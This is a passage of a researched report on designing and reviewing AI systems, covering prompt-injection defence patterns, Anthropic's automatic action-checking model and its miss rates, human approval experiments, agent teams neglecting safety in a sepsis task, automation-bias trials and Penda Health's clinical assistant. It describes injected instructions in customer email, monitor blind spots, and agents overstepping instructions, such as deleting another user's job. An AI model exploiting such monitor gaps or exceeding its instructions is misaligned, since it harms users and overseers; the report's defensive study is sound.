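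Developers can train models to resist such instructions and add detectors for them, but neither measure is guaranteed to work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore assume that the model can be fooled, and propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it limits the agent | What can still go wrong |
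|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It may pick the wrong action, or the list may lack the right one |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | The text can change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can cause a false answer about itself |
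| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools | The second model can pass on a false value |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program that calls the tools, and the program then runs on the untrusted text | The text can still change what the program sends or stores |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The message can still mislead the earlier search |

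In the refund assistant, a model without tools could read the customer's email and return only an item number from her order. Ordinary code would then check the item and issue the refund. If the email contained a hidden instruction to refund every order in the shop, the instruction could not reach the code, because the model can pass on only an item number. A dishonest customer could still claim falsely that the chair was broken, but she could do the same with a human clerk.

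These designs make agents less flexible. An agent that fixes its plan in advance works poorly when the second step depends on what the first one finds. In another case study, an agent that answers questions from a database can no longer check whether the results are sufficient.

Safeguards against injected text can also lead to omissions. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines could display only passages from the official leaflet. This would prevent it from inventing advice, but a manipulated search may leave out the passage on who should not take the drug.

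Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe these drawbacks but did not measure how many tasks each design completes. They cite the system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) as a working example of the code-then-execute design.

More recent tests cover a different kind of defence, which screens what an agent reads and does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With screening turned on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the injected instructions in 5.83% of attempts with its own automatic review and 19.03% without it.

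Screening can account for very little of Claude's result, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it. Even with zero successes, the true success rate on new scenarios could be as high as about 4%, because the test included only 72 different scenarios. Anthropic does not report how many legitimate tasks the agents completed in this test, so the results don't show whether the protection made them less useful.

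### How carefully people approve actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users check them carefully. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, once per session, changed the text of a permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

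An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six commands that the check had missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6% of the 1,053 commands. The testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own code, and Anthropic published the result to support making the check the default. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss, and the decline over a session is consistent with people getting tired of approving.

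Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the coding agent can read files without approval because reading changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder without approval, since programmers can review the edits using version control, which keeps earlier versions. A second model examines most other actions, including commands and web requests. This model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve something dangerous.

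The second model makes a quick decision, then checks again anything it flagged. This second check reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions. But it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

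Such mistakes can resemble the refund for the chair. In one case, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, even though that job could have belonged to someone else. The check is meant to block this kind of guess. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks a person.

Data from real use give some support for the automatic check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

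People look more carefully at some requests than at others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, although many rejections may have nothing to do with safety. People probably think more carefully when asked to approve one plan than when asked to approve fifty separate commands. The furniture shop could ask staff to approve only refunds above $100, and show the customer's message and the order next to each request. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its experiment suggests that these reviews will help only if the requests are rare and clear.

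### What builders do in practice

Developers can give even a capable model very little freedom. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the model's abilities. Many developers have kept autonomy low by limiting agents to short runs, which leave less room for errors to build up. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people working on 86 agents in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Of the 60 agents for which they had figures, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five.

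Sixteen of the 20 teams also laid out their agents' steps in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works by itself within each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that team did so in an isolated test environment.

Teams also limited their agents' access. One agent that investigates software failures can only read the live system and write a report for an engineer. Another has the same permissions as the employee who uses it. Other teams run code checks on an agent's changes in a test environment before the changes reach the live system.

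Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules, with many combining methods. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review its work. In two of these teams, experts checked the outputs on which the judge had low confidence and a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal errors in outputs on which the judge had high confidence.

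The survey reached people mainly through professional networks and events, so its percentages may not represent all builders. It also didn't measure how much harm is prevented by the choices builders reported. The step counts are probably out of date, because by August 2026 Anthropic was promoting its automatic check as a way to leave agents running for hours.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

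Giving each agent a narrow job limits the damage it can do, but can also mean that no agent checks the whole product. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

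The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, that budget paid for only 14 treatments, so no software could meet both goals. The agents had to choose between missing at least half the cases and exceeding the budget.

Teams made worse choices for patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases that the team's software caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But a more capable model doesn't always have a larger gap. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at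 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on patient data, less likely to notice that it missed sepsis cases, and less likely to fix it when they did. Across all five models, software written by single agents caught 24 points more cases than software written by teams. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points. On the news task, these behaviours explained much less of the gap.

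Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat improved the sepsis results for some models, but the average gain could have been due to chance.

Naming one programmer as safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points on average, enough to close the gap with single agents. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work added 15 points, and doing both added 32. The specification seems to have made agents' choices more cautious, though it didn't make them test more. The combination was also the most reliable on the news task, although one model's team remained 8 points behind its single agent. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may respond differently.

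The safety lead could change any file in the project, which conflicts with least privilege. Limiting the lead to sending work back might not be enough, since the reviewers in the experiment could do that and still didn't reliably help. A sensible compromise would be to let the lead edit everything in a test copy and require a person's approval before the result goes live.

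## Randomised experiments on people who use or review model output

Approval requests, flagged citations and withheld answers all leave a decision to a person, so their value depends on what that person does. The testers who reviewed an agent's commands caught about one in seven dangerous commands. Other researchers have run experiments with physicians, law students and members of the public, randomly choosing either who could use a model or who received advice containing deliberate errors.

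### How experiments measure automation bias

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. The opposite fault is under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms are a common cause of under-reliance.

Both faults affect whether review is worthwhile. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 30% of its errors but also changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. The final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 88.5%, which is slightly worse than the model alone. Review raises accuracy only if

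(1 − a) × c > a × d

where a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and d is the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. This gets harder as models improve. With a model that is right 99% of the time, even a reviewer who catches every error lowers accuracy by spoiling more than about 1% of the right answers. But a reviewer who stops one fatal dose while spoiling several trivial answers has still reduced the risk.

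Good models make few errors, so researchers insert errors to measure how often people catch them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

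People defer to advice from other people as well as from machines. In another experiment in the same paper, Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate under either label. A hospital that replaces the model with a colleague's second opinion could therefore have a similar problem.

Another method is to record people's own judgement before they see the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. Those 38 cases give an automation bias rate of about 7%. That is much lower than the radiologists' results suggest, but the 560 assessments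 include those in which the AI was right, so the experts must have abandoned a right answer in more than 7% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make them do this more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

### Physicians who received partly wrong advice

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for half of the physicians and were unaltered for the rest.

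Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice. The partly wrong advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the average score was about 28 points lower on the cases with errors.

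The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the 14-point loss may come from not having correct advice rather than from automation bias. A physician who couldn't have solved a case alone would score worse with wrong advice than with right advice, even if she ignored the wrong advice. The course clearly didn't eliminate automation bias, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had taken it.

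In other trials, clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one, according to reviews from 2026 summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), although the gain varied widely and many of the trials had weaknesses. The gain can be large when the user knows little and the model is usually right. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those without.

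The title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests that the same physician can benefit from good advice and be misled by bad advice. In the experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with help from a model that cited its sources. The researchers didn't mention in the invitation that some answers and citations were wrong.

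### Members of the public with a chatbot

Unlike doctors, most patients who use a model can't judge which symptoms matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name the conditions they were considering and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

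When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and much of the information was lost during their conversations. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

| Where a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
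|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation between the model and a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop between the first two rows is partly due to missing information. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 the participant's first message left out important details. Participants supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes, such as focusing on a minor detail or recommending Australia's emergency number.

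The drop to the last row occurred after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, so they chose from the suggestions only slightly better than chance. They could judge a suggestion by its tone, and one participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

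Small differences in a user's wording could lead to dangerous advice. According to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), two participants described the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The second had written that it was the "worst headache ever" and had come on suddenly. A designer could reduce this risk by requiring users to answer a short fixed list of questions, including whether the pain began suddenly, before they receive any advice.

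Participants who used a model chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The models' own errors were part of the problem, since they chose the right action only 56.3% of the time when working alone. Participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a script, whereas someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully or be too frightened to do so.

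Standard tests did not predict these failures. In several comparisons, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users reached the right answer. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their scores were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. A developer who tests a public chatbot only on exam questions or simulated patients could miss the problem.

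#### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are far behind those of late 2026. Newer models should name the right condition and action more often when they have the full facts. Much of the recent evidence doesn't show whether they also get those facts from a worried user, because it comes from tests without human users.

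In the best-known example, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on cases written by clinicians. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In these cases, it advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately, according to Ranji in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*. Advisory Board (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the test didn't reflect normal use, because the chatbot is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and add context. That objection is fair, but Bean and colleagues found that many users don't add the missing details.

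*Evaluation format* repeated parts of the ChatGPT Health test and found that the way researchers pose the questions affects the failure rate, but did not find that natural conversation solves the problem. A Chinese trial with 6,360 participants more closely repeats the experiment by Bean and colleagues. It finished in July 2025, according to the registry record for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. The trial compared people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, and also recorded each person's unaided first guess. Its results should show whether the earlier findings extend to another model and country.

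### Law students with two kinds of tool

Legal work produces documents that others can check for invented authorities. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) compared two AI tools used by 127 law students. Vincent AI, made by the legal publisher vLex, uses RAG. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem before answering. Each student completed two assignments with each tool and two without AI (Michigan Law, 2025). The assignments included a client email, a contract and an analysis of a complaint.

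o1-preview and Vincent AI both improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments, o1-preview by about 10% to 28% and Vincent AI by 8% to 15%. They also reduced the time spent on five of the six, by 12% to 37%. But the evidence on accuracy was mixed, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Clear and confident writing is useful to a supervising lawyer, but it can also make a legal mistake harder to notice.

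The researchers found 11 hallucinations in work done with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent AI and 4 without AI. Each condition had about 254 assignments, so the rate was roughly one hallucination per 23 assignments with o1-preview and one per 60 to 85 in the other two conditions. vLex advertised the result in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) as fewer hallucinations than humans, but the difference between 3 and 4 is too small to support that claim. The difference between 3 and 11 suggests that Vincent AI's document search helped reduce hallucinations, though the numbers are small and the tools differed in other ways.

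These hallucinations were in work that students submitted, so the students had a chance to remove them first. The counts don't include any that they caught. Both tools are now old, and many current products combine document search with a reasoning model.

In a later trial at Minnesota, about 100 students used AI to revise memos. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weak memos often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. Every student used AI at that stage, so there was no comparison group. Some of the pattern could be chance, because an unusually good first draft is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. Whether AI makes good work worse still deserves a proper test, because high-stakes applications usually rely on experts for review.

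### Interfaces that encourage better review

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing, in which an interface makes people think before accepting advice, for example by having them decide first. Such interfaces reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but people liked the most effective designs least.

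Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, varied when 70 American clinicians saw advice from a customised GPT-4. One group saw the model's diagnosis before giving their own. The other group first gave a diagnosis using conventional resources and then saw the model's opinion. In both groups, the model also summarised where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed.

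The clinicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the model's opinion and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 85%, and the model alone scored 87%. The difference in overall score between the two orders could have been due to chance, but on final diagnoses and next steps, the clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

This result is consistent with the research on cognitive forcing. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the model was more accurate than the clinicians, so anything that led clinicians to follow it would tend to raise their scores. The benefit of deciding first should appear when the model is wrong. Among the clinicians who decided first, revision improved the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and worsened them in 12. Among clinicians who followed the instructions, deciding first added about a minute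 and a half to a case that otherwise took ten and a half minutes.

The trial also revealed an easily fixed design fault. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% of the time when the model went first. When the model went second, it had received the clinician's answer and was apparently repeating it. If a clinician decides too early that the 78-year-old woman's tiredness comes from her heart drug, a model that has received that diagnosis may simply repeat it. The application should have the model produce its diagnoses before it receives the clinician's, even if the clinician sees the model's list later.

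#### Expressing doubt and showing sources

In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how a model's expressions of uncertainty affected people answering medical questions. When the model's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects. Expressing doubt about correct answers would make people rely on the model too little, so these phrases can help only if the model is less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

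In 2025 Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the interface also showed sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself. *Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem alone. For example, checking a 5 mg dose takes a few seconds when the patient's latest kidney result appears next to the dose limit for that result, but assessing a paragraph about why the dose is appropriate takes more effort. Sources don't help if nobody opens them, and the physicians who answered questions about skin conditions still relied on wrong answers even though the cited passages were available.

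#### An accuracy rating for each case

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating supplied by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

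The gain of 7.6 points is about half the loss in the 2025 trial, though the two trials used different models. The gain may be smaller in practice because the researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice by hand, and other models can probably spot such alterations more easily than natural mistakes that they would make too. The average score also combines right and wrong advice, so it can't show whether the warnings made physicians reject any good recommendations.

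### Whether human review reduces harm or moves the blame

The best argument for human review is that people and models often make different mistakes, as physicians and GPT-5.4 did in the NOHARM experiment. A clinician can know that a patient never takes her evening tablets, which a model can't learn from the record if nobody wrote it down. Even a reviewer who stops only a fifth of serious errors reduces harm, provided she causes less than she prevents. Review also gives the patient someone to question and someone who can reverse the decision.

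Critics reply that organisations often hold the reviewer responsible while taking away what they need to do a real review. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. For example, a hospital may buy an assistant to save clinicians time but leave them no time to check the notes it writes. The clinicians still sign those notes, so they may be blamed for any errors they miss.

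Interviews with 36 graduate students support part of this criticism. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which users notice a failure, add a checking routine, and then find reasons to accept the remaining risk until the next failure. Employers and universities rarely see this work. The students also felt they would fall behind if they gave up the tools. The interviews can't show how common this is in hospitals or law firms, but a nurse with a queue of drafts to approve faces similar pressure.

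The two arguments are compatible, because the benefit of review depends on how an organisation sets it up. A reviewer needs time, the evidence on screen and the authority to reject the output, and the organisation needs to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. If nobody has measured this, it is safer to treat review as a reminder that the output may be wrong than as protection against errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and accountability, so the catch rate from one trial doesn't transfer to a different workplace.

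### From a one-hour experiment to months of use

In both of the trials by Qazi and colleagues, half of the altered sets of advice were wrong. Experiments with planted errors could underestimate automation bias in routine work, because a clinician who sees that many errors may become suspicious within the hour, while one whose assistant has been right 200 times in a row may stop checking its advice. They could also overestimate it, because a doctor with a real patient can order another test, ask a colleague or see that the treatment isn't working. Whether they underestimate or overestimate the bias overall probably depends on the job.

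Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision aids and found that only 51 dealt with how people change through repeated use. They separate the effect of assistance into parts:

effect of long-term use = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change when someone gets help for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between a long-term user and a first-time user on the same task. Suppose an assistant improves decisions at a hospital by 10 points at first, but habituation later reduces that gain by 6. A one-day trial would measure a gain of 10 points, but the hospital would eventually get only 4. The habituation effect can also be positive, if users learn when to trust the tool.

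A separate measure, the skilling effect, compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. If the effect is negative, clinicians will perform worse than they did before they had the tool whenever the system is down. In the Minnesota trial, students who had used AI to prepare did better on the next stage, which they completed without it. This is encouraging, but it covers only one sequence of assignments.

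Many trials switch the assistant on and off at random from case to case, so they can't separate its immediate effect on a decision from its lasting effect on the clinician. By the twentieth case, a clinician's unassisted decisions may reflect what she learned, or stopped doing, in the assisted ones. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the assistant throughout, giving others no access, and having the rest start or stop at different times. A hospital introducing an assistant ward by ward could stagger the starts at little extra cost. Measuring lost skill is harder, because some clinicians would have to give up the assistant after coming to depend on it.

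## Trials in working clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has twice tested an AI assistant by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The assistant, AI Consult, reads what a clinician types into a patient's record and comments on it. Few applications have been documented so fully in public, from the first design to how patients were doing two weeks after a visit.

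Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete an internship and then see patients on their own. One of them says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

### From a button to a background check

Clinicians had to click a button to get comments from version 1 of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024. They used it in only about 60% of visits, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which audited this version, reports a rate of 46.8% for July to September 2024, with use rising in nearly every clinic.

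Clicking the button often led to nothing. In 62% of the 1,469 audited records, the clinician made no change in response to the advice. When the advice was harmful, clinicians adopted at least part of it in 58% of cases. But of the 547 records that contained a safety problem before the clinician consulted the tool, the tool reduced the risk in only 22%. (These are the 118 cases mentioned earlier. The detailed results count 67 of them as fully resolved and 51 as partly resolved.)

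The two percentages measure different things, although they make it look as if clinicians preferred bad advice to good. Automation bias may explain part of the gap, but when the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the tool had mostly endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Following that advice meant leaving the record alone, whereas following good advice usually meant changing it.

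Version 2, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. It covers five parts of the record: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. When a clinician finishes typing in one of these fields and moves on, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions summarise Kenyan guidelines and describe what Penda's clinics can offer. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

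OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis did not explain these results, and the clinician added a diagnosis of iron-deficiency anaemia.

Even after a red alert, the clinician can close the window and change nothing. In the terms of ISO/IEC Guide 51, AI Consult is therefore closer to information for the user than to a guard, although the user can't avoid seeing it.

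### When and how often to interrupt

People who receive too many trivial or mistaken alerts stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Penda's developers had to decide when the software should check the record and how serious a problem should be to trigger an alert.

An early option was to check the record only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Checking after each field gave them the advice earlier but created a fault. If a red alert about one field appeared while the clinician was typing in the next, the software treated closing the alert as leaving the new field, checked the half-written note and raised another red alert. Testers got repeated pop-ups until the engineers stopped the software from treating a closed alert as a finished field.

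The threshold for each colour depends on definitions and examples in the model's instructions. Penda made missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, a reason for a red alert, because a clinician can't choose tests sensibly without them. It became more lenient about gaps in the patient's history because, although those alerts were reasonable, acting on all of them would have required a very different way of taking notes. After the launch, Penda also stopped the tool from requesting children's blood pressure readings, which its clinics don't routinely take.

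The earliest design had only red alerts. Penda added yellow for problems worth mentioning but not worth an interruption, and added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was coming. Clinicians also had to wait longer once many of them were using the tool at the same time, so the engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

Korom and colleagues later compared the final colours with the judgement of physicians who reviewed the records. For clinicians without access, the software had worked out the colours but not displayed them.

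| Part of the visit | Error rate when the last colour was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours are informative for treatment and diagnosis but not for tests, so alerts about tests take up clinicians' attention without identifying the visits most likely to contain an error. Clinicians may also take a green tick for treatment to mean that the plan is right, but the physicians judged that a third of the visits with that tick contained a treatment error.

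Well-chosen alerts were not enough on their own. During the first month, the last alert was red in 35% to 40% of visits, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and told each clinician how often they left an alert red and how they ranked. It also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicine. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

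As a target, this measure rewards clinicians for following the software's alerts even when the alerts are wrong. An organisation that adopts it should also review a sample of the alerts that clinicians followed.

### The 2025 quality improvement study

The study by Korom and colleagues covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

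In the main period, after the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Errors in taking the history fell by 32% and errors in ordering tests by 10%. These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, which implies the share of visits with a treatment error fell from roughly 57% to 49%. This is a useful improvement, but about half of all visits still had a treatment error by the panel's standard.

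In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. The later improvement was probably due in large part to the coaching, though Penda was also fixing technical faults during that first month. A clinic that installed the same software without the coaching might see little benefit.

The physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Their kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance, were between 0.22 and 0.29, compared with 0.78 among the physicians who checked answers for the NOHARM benchmark. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference between groups harder to detect rather than creating a false one. The tool also encouraged clinicians to write more, which is a more serious concern because a fuller record may look like better care to someone who sees only the record. By the end of the study, the median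 note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

Clinicians may also have learned from using the tool. The share of their visits that triggered a red alert on the first check of some part of the record fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end, while the rate for clinicians without the tool stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned to record the details the software checked for. First alerts about treatment fell too, which makes it less likely that better note-taking explains the whole change.

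OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the records, and took part in the analysis and reporting. It also advised on the tool's development, and the tool runs on its model. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how far OpenAI's involvement could have influenced the result, but an independent test was still needed.

The study found no clear benefit for patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those seen by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those seen by clinicians without it, a difference that chance could explain. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine went elsewhere for care less often than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because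 they had wanted a medicine and received it.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and its reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two reports concerned patients who died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool. The software had generated several red alerts in the background, but nobody saw them. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool. The software recommended oxygen, but the alerts were unreliable in the first month, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

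### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), reports a larger test of patients' outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without version 2. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had supplied computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

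The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in followed up by phone on days 3 and 14. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned referral to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, and death. Physicians on an expert panel, who also did not know the patient's group, decided which events counted as treatment failure.

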